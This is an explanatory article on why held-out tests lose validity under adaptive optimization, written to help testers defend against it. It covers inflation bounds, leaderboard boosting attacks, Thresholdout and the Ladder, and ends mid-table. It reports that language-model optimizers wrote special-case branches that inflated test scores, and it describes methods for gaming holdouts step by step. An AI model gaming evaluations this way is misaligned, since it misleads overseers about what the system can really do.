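# Which evaluation dimensions an optimizer can enumerate, and why that decides whether a holdout stays valid

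## What does a held-out test promise, and what is an evaluation axis?

A held-out test, or *holdout*, is a set of test cases that developers set aside while they build and tune something. They then use it to check whether the result also works on cases that played no part in the tuning. This is standard in machine learning, where researchers split their examples into one part for training and another for testing. It also applies to any program, prompt or design that someone improves by repeated trial.

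*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes what may be the first such split, from around 1960. Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs had mailed Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers, stored on punch cards. Bledsoe tuned a recognition program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, where it got about 60% of the characters wrong. The result was poor but informative, because a score on the 40 familiar writers could have reflected their particular handwriting, and a useful program had to read other people's handwriting too.

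A holdout score can become misleading when a person or program repeatedly changes a product to raise it. Whether it does depends on what that person or program could find out or guess about the test, and on which cases the score is supposed to represent.

### One filter, many widths

Imagine a program that blurs photographs. Its score is the share of photographs for which it returns the correct picture within a tenth of a second. Its makers tune it on photographs 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide. Before release, they want to test it once at a new width, and they are choosing between 2,048 and 1,371 pixels.

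The *optimizer* is whoever or whatever rewrites the program to raise its score, such as an engineer, a search algorithm or a language model. Each version of the program is a *candidate*. An *evaluation axis* is one property along which test cases can differ, such as width, colour depth or strength of blur. A *configuration* is a choice of one value for each axis that defines a test case, such as a width of 512 pixels, 8-bit colour and a light blur.

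Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had language models write programs for graphics processors and scored the programs at configurations of this kind, with axes such as problem size and the distribution of the input data. Gallego's definitions carry over to the filter. Write Y(c, x) for the score of candidate c on case x. The *population score* J(c) is the average of Y(c, x) over all the cases the claim is about. The *measured score* is the average over the n cases that the tester actually ran:

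Ĵ(c) = [Y(c, x₁) + … + Y(c, xₙ)] / n

*Inflation* is the measured score minus the population score, Ĵ(c) − J(c).

Suppose the optimizer produces a candidate with four fast routines, each tuned by hand for a single width: 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 pixels. It includes 2,048 because that is the obvious next width after 256, 512 and 1,024. The candidate succeeds on 95% of photographs at those four widths. Photographs of any other width go to a neglected general routine, which succeeds on 40%. The makers want to make a claim about photographs of every width from 200 to 4,000 pixels, all equally common. The fast routines cover only four of those 3,801 widths, so the population score is 40.1%. A test at 2,048 pixels gives 95%, about 55 points too high, while a test at 1,371 gives 40%, close to the population score.

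Real optimizers produce candidates like this one. Two of the winning programs in Gallego's experiment treated grid sizes that are powers of two specially. The held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed them only because neither is a power of two.

### Why a single use is trustworthy

A holdout gets its authority from the order of events. The optimizer finishes the candidate, and only then does the tester draw the cases, or at least reveal anything about them. Each case then yields an independent score between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the population score. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the average of n such scores can stray:

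P(|Ĵ(c) − J(c)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the 95% margin, ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 cases, this is √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the measured score is within 4.3 percentage points of the population score in at least 95% of draws. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. This margin is cautious for right-or-wrong scores well away from 50%, where a sharper inequality can shrink it by up to about half, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

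The formula uses no information about the candidate, so the margin is 4.3 points whether the candidate is a neural network or a page of code. Nor does the margin depend on how long the optimizer spent on the candidate or whether the optimizer's intentions were good or bad.

The formula does require the candidate to be independent of the holdout data. This independence makes the estimate valid, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A filter that stores the finished result for each of the 1,000 test photographs would score 100%, but we could not infer from that score how it will do on the next photograph. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because someone built the filter around the cases that were supposed to sample its behaviour.

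Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that together justify reading a holdout score as an estimate of performance on new cases. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, there must be enough of it, and it must consist of independent draws from one distribution. The last condition is easy to overlook but matters a great deal for the filter. Suppose the tester collects 1,000 photographs, all 2,048 pixels wide. The 4.3-point margin then holds for photographs of that width. For a claim about widths in general, the tester has only one observation, and the same formula with n = 1 gives a margin of 136 points on a 100-point scale. Testing at one width can expose a bad candidate but can't show that a candidate works at other widths. If the tester instead draws a new width at random for each of the 1,000 photographs, the margin for the general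 claim is 4.3 points.

### Valid for which population?

Whether the filter's 95% is inflated depends on what its makers claim about it, even if the program and the measurement stay the same. If the filter serves a website that stores every photograph at 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 pixels, those four widths are the entire population. The population score is then also 95%, so there is no inflation, and the four fast routines are good engineering.

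Researchers in psychological and educational testing have long held that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a score, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without specifying a claim. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this view to AI. A single benchmark result can strongly support a claim about further items from the same template but give very little support to a claim about open-ended professional work. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore require researchers to start by writing down the intended inference, before collecting evidence for or against it.

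A routine step in preparing data can change which population a test samples. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1998. In the data it came from, employees of the US Census Bureau had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. Hardt and Recht recount that MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them again. The original split would test how well a program trained on one group reads the handwriting of another, while the reshuffled split tests how well it reads more digits from the same mixture. Both tests are sound, but a developer who cites the reshuffled score as evidence about unfamiliar groups of writers is making a claim about a population that the test did not sample.

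### Learning the test and guessing it

An optimizer can defeat a holdout by learning from its scores. Suppose the filter's tester picks a width of 1,371, keeps it secret, and reports after each revision only whether the score went up or down. The optimizer can make the program fail on purpose for half of the 3,801 widths and see whether the score drops. That tells it which half contains the test width, and it can then split that half the same way. Twelve answers are enough to find the width, because 2¹² is 4,096, which is more than 3,801. The optimizer then hand-tunes a fast routine for 1,371, and the candidate scores 95% on the test while its population score is still close to 40%.

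Few developers would search this deliberately, but one who keeps every revision that raises the holdout score will also keep some that help only on those cases. Richard Duda and Peter Hart called this mistake "training on the testing data" in a 1973 textbook quoted by Hardt and Recht. Later textbooks advise researchers to keep the test set in a vault until the analysis is over. Machine-learning practitioners instead put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. How quickly repeated use makes a score unreliable depends on how many answers the tester gives and how detailed they are.

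An optimizer can guess a held-out value without any score from the holdout. It wrote the routine for 2,048 before the candidate containing it had run on the holdout; the value followed from the pattern in the visible tests. In other cases, a published standard may leave only a few values worth testing, or someone may reveal the value. For example, three of the twelve task descriptions in one of Gallego's two test suites named the held-out configuration by mistake.

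Keeping a test width secret does not stop an optimizer from guessing it. The test at 2,048 followed the usual precautions, since the optimizer finished the candidate first and the tester looked only once. Its weakness was the choice of width. People choose 2,048 because it is the natural next value, and the optimizer can choose it for the same reason. Had the tester drawn one width at random from all 3,801, one of the four favoured widths would have come up about once in 950 tests. A value like 1,371 is therefore hard to guess, but the halving search showed that it gives no protection once the optimizer starts receiving scores.

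### Three lists that are easy to confuse

Arguments about holdouts often depend on how many possibilities there are, and people can misunderstand each other by counting different things. A short list of likely test values usually weakens a holdout, while a short list of candidates, or of answers from the tester, strengthens it.

| What is on the list | In the filter example | Effect of a short list |
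|---|---|---|
| Test values the optimizer can name | 2,048, perhaps also 4,096 and 1,920 | Usually harmful: the optimizer can prepare for each value separately |
| Candidates the optimizer could submit | Twenty versions, all finished before the test | Protective: few chances of a lucky score |
| Answers the tester could return | "Better" or "not better" | Protective: little to learn from |

Hoeffding's inequality shows why a short list of candidates protects a held-out test. If the optimizer fixes M candidates before the tester draws the cases, the chance that at least one gets a misleading score is at most M times the chance for a single candidate. Bertran and colleagues give the resulting margin of error as √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted risk of error. Because of the logarithm, the margin grows slowly as the list gets longer. With 1,000 cases and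 a 5% risk, it is 4.3 percentage points for one candidate, 5.8 for twenty, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million. The margin covers all the candidates at once, so it still holds if the makers report only the best one.

Giving the optimizer few answers helps because it limits how many final candidates the optimizer can reach. Yes-or-no answers to k questions allow at most 2ᵏ sequences of replies, and an optimizer that sees nothing else of the holdout can reach at most one final candidate for each sequence. Dwork and colleagues use this counting argument to guarantee validity even when an analyst chooses each step based on earlier results. Twelve answers were enough to find one secret width, but against 1,000 photographs whose widths the tester drew at random, twelve answers allow at most 4,096 final candidates, and the margin is 7.7 points.

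Bertran and colleagues tried both restrictions on AI agents that do machine-learning research. In one experiment, they summarised an agent's strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The short prompt limited how many different strategies they could pass on. In another experiment, they told the agent only whether each model it submitted had beaten the best one so far, which is one bit of information per model.

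If the list of test values is short, the optimizer can write a separate routine for each one and neglect all other values. Gallego makes the idea of a nameable value precise using the probability of the most likely single value. Separate routines do no harm when the list is the whole population, as on the website with four widths, because there are no other values to neglect. An optimizer may also name every test value but still write one good routine for all of them, and then the gain extends to other values too.

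Keeping the lists of candidates and answers short does not protect against guessing. Even if the filter's makers submitted one candidate for one score, with no feedback beforehand, a test at width 2,048 would still overstate the filter's performance across all widths by 55 points.

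## How fast does feedback from a holdout make its score misleading?

How an optimizer uses its holdout scores matters more than how many times it consults the holdout. If it tests 1,000 candidates chosen in advance, each score is nearly as trustworthy as if it had tested only one. But if it uses earlier scores to design each new candidate, the same number of tests can remove most of the guarantee that the scores are accurate.

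### A list written in advance

Suppose the makers of the blur filter have 1,000 versions of it and 10,000 test photographs, whose widths the tester drew at random from the whole range. The earlier margin for a fixed list, √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n), rests on the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Here the margin is √(ln 40,000 / 20,000) ≈ 0.023, so there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of the truth. The margin for a single version would be 1.4 points.

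The margin covers the whole list, so the optimizer can see full scores, test the versions in any order, skip most of them and stop whenever it likes. The versions can also be similar to one another. The extra 0.9 points allow for the chance that the optimizer picks a version that scored well by luck, and every scoring method needs some allowance of this kind. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that even for a list fixed in advance, the worst-case error in tracking the best candidate is at least of order √(ln M / n).

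### When each candidate depends on earlier answers

Now suppose the optimizer writes version 2 after learning how version 1 did. Version 2 then depends partly on the test photographs, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. As *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out, this dependence arises even if the test set stays hidden and no test example leaks into training.

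We can get around this by extending the counting argument used earlier for twelve yes-or-no answers to every candidate the optimizer might submit. We can list them all before anyone draws the test cases. If the tester replies only "better" or "not better", the first candidate is fixed, the second is one of two and the third is one of four. Over T rounds, these possibilities form a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1 candidates. A real run follows only one path through the tree, but the union bound can cover every branch. If the optimizer makes random choices, as a language model does when it generates text, we can imagine drawing its random numbers beforehand. These numbers are independent of the test cases, and once we know them the tree is fixed.

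Gallego gives the general version. A reply that can take F different values leaks log₂F bits, and k is the total over all rounds. The tree, including the program the optimizer started with, then contains at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. If scores span a range B, each candidate has a chance of at most exp(−2Nr²/B²) of scoring more than r too high on N cases. Multiplying this by 2ᵏ⁺¹, setting the result equal to an accepted risk β and solving for r gives:

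r = B · √( [(k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the run has a measured score more than r above its population score. For 1,000 yes-or-no comparisons on the same 10,000 photographs, with β = 0.05, r is √((1,001 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 20,000) ≈ 0.187, or about 19 points. That is eight times the fixed list's margin of 2.3 points, and matching that margin would take roughly 660,000 photographs. The number of test cases needed for a given margin grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates when the list is fixed, but in proportion to the number of comparisons when the optimizer adapts.

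More detailed feedback makes the tree wider. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around a language model, calculates how much different kinds of feedback can reveal per round. The table applies its counts to 100 candidates and 10,000 right-or-wrong cases, using the formulas above for the margins.

| Reply after each candidate | Bits per reply | Largest overstatement, at 95% |
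|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 points |
| Better or not better | 1 | 6.0 points |
| Number of correct cases | 13.3 | 21.5 points |
| Which cases improved and which got worse | up to 15,850 | no guarantee |

Scores on small test sets become unreliable after even less feedback. In Gallego's experiment with GPU programs, the models saw results on only three configurations per task. Over ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round would give a margin of 1.33 times the score's entire range. The actual feedback was a decimal speed for each configuration, about 1,920 bits in all, which gives a margin of 15 times the range. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations with one-bit replies and about 67,000 with decimal speeds.

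A tester can often get a smaller margin by counting only the sequences of replies that could occur. Most attempts in a long search fail, so most replies are "not better", which leaves few sequences to count. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. With 5,000 test cases, their margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, whereas counting all 2⁵⁰ sequences would give 6.2. If the filter's tester agreed beforehand to stop after 20 improvements, the margin for 1,000 comparisons would fall from 19 points to about 7. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this kind of counting to AI agents that rewrite themselves. In its procedure, the agent learns only whether each change passed, and the accepted risk of error is divided among all possible sequences of these decisions.

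### Why a grid is safer than an open-ended search

Suppose the filter has three dials with ten settings each, which makes 1,000 combinations. An optimizer might start in the middle, turn one dial for as long as the score rises, and then switch to another. Each step depends on earlier results, but every candidate is still one of the 1,000 combinations, so the margin stays at 2.3 points even if the tester reports full scores. A grid of a million combinations would have a margin of only 3.0 points.

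An optimizer that can rewrite the code has no such list. After 1,000 yes-or-no replies, its tree has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Only the smaller of the grid and the tree matters, so a grid helps most when the search is long or the feedback is detailed.

This protection lasts only as long as the list stays fixed. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid and the makers add more settings beyond it, they have started an open-ended search. The same happens if they blend the ten best versions and weight each by its holdout score, because the blend wasn't on the list.

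### Fourteen points from six answers

The 19 points are an upper bound, and an ordinary search might fall far short of it. Gallego shows how close an optimizer can get to that bound using only yes-or-no answers, without improving the population score.

The attack needs a *fingerprint*, meaning a feature by which a candidate recognises which test case or configuration it faces and behaves differently on it. For the filter, width will do. Divide the widths into 12 bands that are equally common in the population, and suppose the hidden test set has 48 photographs, so about four per band. A photograph earns a full mark if the filter's output is right and fast, half a mark if it is right but slow, and nothing if it is wrong. The ordinary filter is always right but slow, so it scores 50%. The attack then goes as follows:

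1. The optimizer pairs the bands: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, which makes six pairs.
2. It submits a version that earns full marks in band 1, nothing in band 2 and half marks everywhere else, and asks whether this version scores at least as well as the ordinary filter.
3. Because every other band cancels out, the reply reveals whether band 1 or band 2 has more of the hidden photographs. If they have equally many, either reply will do.
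4. It asks the same question about the other five pairs.
5. It builds a final version that earns full marks in the fuller band of each pair and nothing in the other.

Suppose the six pairs contain 6 and 2, 5 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 4, 2 and 6, and 6 and 3 photographs. The fuller bands then hold 31 of the 48 photographs, so the final version scores 64.6% on the holdout. In the population, the two bands of each pair are equally common, so the full marks and the zeros balance and the score is still 50%. Six bits of feedback have therefore inflated the holdout score by 14.6 points.

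That draw is typical, since inflation averaged about 14 points in Gallego's simulation of this case. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, at about 3 points on average, and the ceiling for six bits and 48 cases is 29 points. At the simulation's rate, 1,000 comparisons on 10,000 cases would inflate the score by about 12.5 points, against a ceiling of 19. Both the attack's inflation and the ceiling grow with the square root of the number of bits per case, so a better proof could lower the ceiling for optimizers of this kind by at most a constant factor.

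The construction is artificial in that Gallego's optimizer is designed to give up real improvement so that everything it gains is inflation. An optimizer that can get full marks in any band it chooses could get them in all 12 and have a better filter. It is more realistic to assume that a program can treat groups of cases differently, since a program often has to read the width or another setting to run at all. In Gallego's experiment, language models wrote branches that treat groups differently without being told to.

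### Sixty-three percent on coin flips

Dwork and colleagues inflated a holdout score with a routine data analysis in which the analyst uses the holdout as a safeguard, so inflation doesn't require sabotage or a program that recognises its test.

They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can predict such labels correctly more than 50% of the time. The analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training data, then did the same on the holdout. The analyst kept an attribute only if both correlations had the same sign and both were at least one standard deviation from zero. The 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations were then combined into a classifier, in which each attribute counted for or against a label according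 to the sign of its correlation.

Over 100 repetitions, this classifier averaged more than 63% accuracy on both the training data and the holdout, but only about 50% on fresh data. An analyst who saw the matching training and holdout scores would probably have taken them as evidence that the classifier worked.

A short calculation explains the 63%. By chance, about 16% of the attributes have a correlation with the label that exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction, so about 5%, or 500 of the 10,000, do so in the same direction on both sets of data. The holdout correlations of these selected attributes average about 0.015 in size, so a classifier using only one of them would get about 50.6% of the holdout labels right. But the analyst gives each attribute the sign of its correlation, so over 500 attributes the correlations add up to about 7.6. The random variation in the sum grows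 only with the square root of 500, to about 22. The signal is therefore about one-third the size of the noise, which is enough to get about 63% of the holdout labels right.

The holdout estimates were close to the true values for all 10,000 attributes, because the attributes were a fixed list and the union bound covers them. The score became misleading in the last step, when the analyst used the holdout results to build a classifier that was not on the list. About 3,200 attributes passed the training check, and the analyst got one yes-or-no answer from the holdout for each. Under the formula for leaked bits, those answers could inflate the score by up to 33 points, and the actual inflation was 13 points.

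### Climbing a leaderboard by voting

In a machine-learning competition, entrants typically receive the test cases without the correct labels. They submit a list of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did. Blum and Hardt describe a "boosting attack" by which an entrant can climb the leaderboard without looking at the test cases. For labels that are either 0 or 1, the entrant does the following:

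1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep every list that the leaderboard scores as at least half right.
3. For each test case, take a majority vote among the lists kept, and submit the result.

About half of the random lists will score slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's labels. With 4,000 labels, the lists that survive beat chance by an average of about 0.6 percentage points. The vote combines these advantages just as Dwork and colleagues' classifier combined weak correlations. After 500 random submissions, the vote's expected accuracy on those labels is about 58%.

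Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The entrant didn't need to know which 4,000. The final submission scored clearly better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which made no difference. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the error in each reported score is no more than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

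In their analysis, the inflation grows at least as fast as √(k/n), the same rate as in Gallego's attack. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple example. An analyst finds the sign of the average of each of d random attributes, then adds the attributes up with those signs. The resulting model's true score is zero, but its expected measured score is √(2d/(πn)).

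A score on n cases typically differs from the true score by an amount on the order of 1/√n. Picking the best of k fixed candidates inflates the score by at most the largest of their k errors, which is only about √(ln k) times a typical one. Someone who combines the k candidates can make their errors add up instead of cancelling, which inflates the score by about √k times a typical error.

In each of these cases the optimizer could have written down every question in advance, because the random lists, the attributes and the pairs of bands don't depend on any reply. It uses the replies only to build the final product. So a tester gains little by requiring all the questions in one batch if the optimizer can still assemble a new candidate from the answers.

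### Could a better way of answering avoid this?

These attacks all work against a tester who reports unaltered scores or comparisons of scores. A more careful tester might add random noise, round heavily or refuse some questions. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) asked how much any such precaution could help.

In the setting that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues study, a tester holds n cases drawn at random from a population. An analyst asks what fraction of the population has some property, and can choose each property after hearing the earlier answers. The tester must always answer within a fixed tolerance of the population value. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the tester can use plain averages over the cases to answer nearly exponentially many questions in n. Dwork and colleagues observe that when the questions are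 adaptive, plain averages can fail after a number of questions proportional to n. Adding noise to the answers raises the limit to about n².

Hardt and Ullman proved that no tester with realistic computing power can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions using a holdout of n cases. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered this limit to order n², so adding noise is close to the best possible method. These results describe growth rates and omit constant factors, so they don't imply that a tester can accurately answer 100 million questions with a holdout of 10,000 cases.

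Both proofs borrow a technique for catching film pirates. A distributor puts different invisible marks in each subscriber's copy. When a pirated version appears, the distributor compares its marks with those in each copy, cuts off a subscriber whose copy contributed, and repeats the process with the next release. Here the analyst corresponds to the distributor, and the tester's hidden cases correspond to the pirates. The analyst sets up a population of 2,000n members and, in each question, uses a code to assign every member a value. An accurate tester's answers gradually reveal which members are in its sample, because those members' values match the answers too well. The analyst sets their values to zero in later questions and continues until it has found nearly all of the sample. It then asks about a property on which the sample is unrepresentative. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the tester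 is left with about 500 useful cases, too few to tell reliably whether a property is absent or belongs to one member in 500.

For the attack to work against every efficient tester, the analyst must be able to do some unusual things:

- **Know the population.** The analyst chooses the population and knows every member of it, though not which members the tester drew.
- **Ask arbitrary questions.** Each question assigns values to individual members as the code requires.
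- **Hide part of the question.** A tester who could read the value of every member would be able to work out the answer without using its sample. The analyst therefore encrypts each value with a key stored in that member's own record, so the tester can read only the values for the cases it holds.

The records must also be long enough that the number of possible records grows faster than any power of n, and the encryption must be secure. Steinke and Ullman show that with much longer records, about n² bits each, even a tester with unlimited computing power fails.

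An engineer tuning a filter doesn't know the whole population. Anyone who did could calculate the filter's population score directly and wouldn't need a holdout. The quadratic limit therefore rules out an efficient method that is safe against every possible analyst, but it is poor evidence about how much an ordinary developer will overfit. The boosting attack is a more practical worry because it requires only the ability to submit labels and read scores.

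The number of cases a tester needs depends on how accurate its answers must be. With a fixed list of questions, halving the allowed error takes four times as many cases. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) shows that with adaptive questions it takes nearly eight times as many, if the answers must be accurate for the tester's own sample as well as for the population.

All these limits apply to a tester who must answer every question accurately. A leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this to avoid the quadratic limit, reporting a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

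## Can a holdout be made safe to reuse?

A tester can answer many adaptive questions from one holdout if each answer reveals very little about the cases in it. Dwork and colleagues do this with Thresholdout, a procedure that reports a result from the holdout only when the training data would give a misleading answer.

### Thresholdout, line by line

The optimizer can study the training cases freely, but it can reach the holdout only through the tester. Before the first question, the tester chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget, and adds a random amount to the threshold. For each candidate, the tester then does the following:

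1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the candidate's average score on the training cases and on the holdout.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two averages.
4. If the gap is no larger than the noisy threshold, report the training average.
5. If the gap is larger, report the holdout average plus some noise, take one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.

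Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A version of the blur filter that scores 82% on the training photographs and 80% on the holdout will usually get the reply "82%". The optimizer could have calculated that number itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close. A version that scores 95% in training and 70% on the holdout will get a reply near 70%, and the budget falls by one.

The noise in step 3 matters because the optimizer knows the training average. With an exact threshold, it could adjust a candidate until the reply changed from one kind to the other, and so work out the holdout average using little of the budget.

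Only candidates with a large gap use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with n, the number of holdout cases, as long as the number of large gaps grows more slowly than n².

### Why privacy limits overfitting

The proof uses *differential privacy*, a property devised to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, someone who sees the output can learn very little about any single record.

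The same property protects a holdout. If the tester replaced one photograph in the holdout with a fresh one from the same population, the optimizer would produce the same candidates with almost the same probabilities. Its final candidate therefore can't, on average, do much better on the original photograph than on the fresh one. With ε = 0.05, the expected holdout score is at most about 1.05 times the expected population score, so if the expected population score is 50%, the expected holdout score is at most 52.6%. Exact scores don't give this protection, because replacing one photograph can change the reply with certainty.

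Two further properties make this useful for adaptive work. Nothing the optimizer does with private replies can make them less private, so the tester needn't know how the optimizer designs its candidates. The privacy losses from successive replies also add up predictably. In the simplest calculation, 100 replies with ε = 0.0005 each have a total ε of 0.05. In a finer calculation, the total for many small losses grows roughly with the square root of their number.

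Adding noise to an average score can hide the effect of a single case only if the average covers many cases. With only three configurations per task, as in Gallego's GPU experiment, one configuration could move the average by a third of the full range. Noise large enough to hide that change would also make the score too inaccurate to use.

### The coin-flip experiment again

Dwork and colleagues repeated their coin-flip experiment, in which a classifier had scored 63% accuracy on an ordinary holdout even though the labels were unpredictable. This time the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. Over 100 runs, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the holdout, and Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of its accuracy.

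A rough calculation shows why. A random attribute's correlations with the label in the training data and the holdout typically differ by about 0.014. That is well below the threshold of 0.04, so Thresholdout usually returns the training correlation, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. A classifier built from the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations is about 70% accurate on the training data but only about 50% accurate on the holdout. This 20-point gap exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout reports a figure near 50% when the analyst asks about the classifier. If the gap had been under 4 points, the reported figure could have been wrong by up to 4 points.

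A tester could also prevent overfitting by returning useless answers, so Dwork and colleagues tried a second dataset in which 20 of the 10,000 attributes did help predict the label. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The experiment used 10,000 holdout cases and settings lower than the proof requires. To answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points, with a 5% risk of error, the proof's formulas require about 1.7 million holdout cases per unit of budget. If the questions were fixed in advance, about 530 cases would be enough in total. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use. The experiment shows that Thresholdout can stop a common kind of accidental overfitting, but it doesn't show that 10,000 cases are enough against a determined attacker.

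They also describe SparseValidate, a procedure that adds no noise. The optimizer can ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a candidate's training score is more than 10 points too high. The tester limits the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. With 1,000 questions and at most ten "yes" answers, there are fewer than 10³⁰ possible sequences of replies, compared with about 10³⁰¹ without the limit on "yes" answers. Bertran and colleagues used the same kind of counting to get a smaller margin when they stopped after seven improvements. With 10,000 cases and a tolerance of 10 points, the formula allows 14 "yes" answers among 1,000 questions. The optimizer learns from a "yes" that a candidate has failed the check, but does not learn the candidate's true score.

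### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a competition organizer chooses a step, such as 6 points. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, the organizer publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the previous best.

Scores run from 0 to 100%, so with a 6-point step an entrant can set at most 17 records, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt count the possible sequences of records and apply Hoeffding's inequality to every submission that could follow from one of them. With 10,000 public cases and a 6-point step, this gives 95% confidence that the displayed score is within about 16 points of the best population score among the submissions so far after 1,000 submissions, and within about 19 points after a million.

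With the best choice of step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n cases, so halving this limit takes about eight times as many cases. Blum and Hardt's lower limit has a square root instead of a cube root, and they left open which limit is closer to the truth.

Organizers may not know what step to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best case by case and publishes the new score if the improvement is larger than its standard error. They call this test "primarily heuristic" because it assumes the submissions don't depend on the public labels.

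They included the automatic version in their simulation of the majority-vote boosting attack, which used 4,000 public labels. To make the attack stronger against the Ladder, the entrant kept only the random lists that set a new record. Averaged over five runs, the Ladder's score was no further from the true score than the luckiest random list's score would be. Each record makes the next harder to set by luck, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and the entrant has too few useful lists to combine.

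Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already accurate, but not how well it prevents overfitting.

### Ways around the Ladder

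An entrant can get more feedback by opening more accounts, because the Ladder keeps a separate record for each one. Zheng (2015) proves in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that the error is at most of order (M log k / n)^(1/3) for an entrant with M accounts, so 27 accounts triple this bound. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, just as on an ordinary leaderboard. On one with 1,000 labels, Zheng's boosting attack raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that an organizer who can't rule out multiple accounts should keep one record for each rank on the leaderboard rather than each entrant.

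Zheng also found a simple attack on the automatic version. The entrant submits a list of 0s and 1s, then swaps one 0 with one 1 and resubmits. If the swap corrects both labels, the score rises by 2/n. The two submissions agree on every other label, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4/n, and the Ladder publishes the improvement. The entrant keeps the swap and tries another pair. A fixed step of 6 points would have hidden these gains.

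Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, describe a *step-forward attack* that works on small datasets. They simulated 120 records with 1,000 attributes, shuffled the outcomes so that no attribute could predict them, and used about a third of the records for the public leaderboard. The attacker submits 1,000 models, each with one attribute, and notes which was the last to set a new best score. The attacker then combines that attribute with each of the other 999, again notes the last model to set a new best score, and keeps adding attributes this way. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, although its error on new data should have been close to 1.

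This is consistent with Blum and Hardt's proof, because its guarantee is too weak to be useful with about 40 public cases. But medical competitions often have small datasets that organizers can't replace. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore suggest publishing an average over random resamples of the public cases, which makes it harder to tell which attribute produced a small gain. A stricter test for a new record also reduced the overfitting.

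*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a version of the majority-vote attack that keeps getting feedback from the Ladder after the original would have stalled. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, which is 4.7 percentage points for n = 4,000 labels, mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack.

### How many cases do adaptive questions need?

A tester who must answer every question accurately needs more cases than a leaderboard does, but far fewer than the best guarantees before November 2026 required. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, prove that about √k/α + 1/α² cases are enough to answer k adaptive questions to within α. They checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 questions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

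| Method | Formula | Error of 2 points | Error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases for every question | k/α² | 25 million | 100 million |
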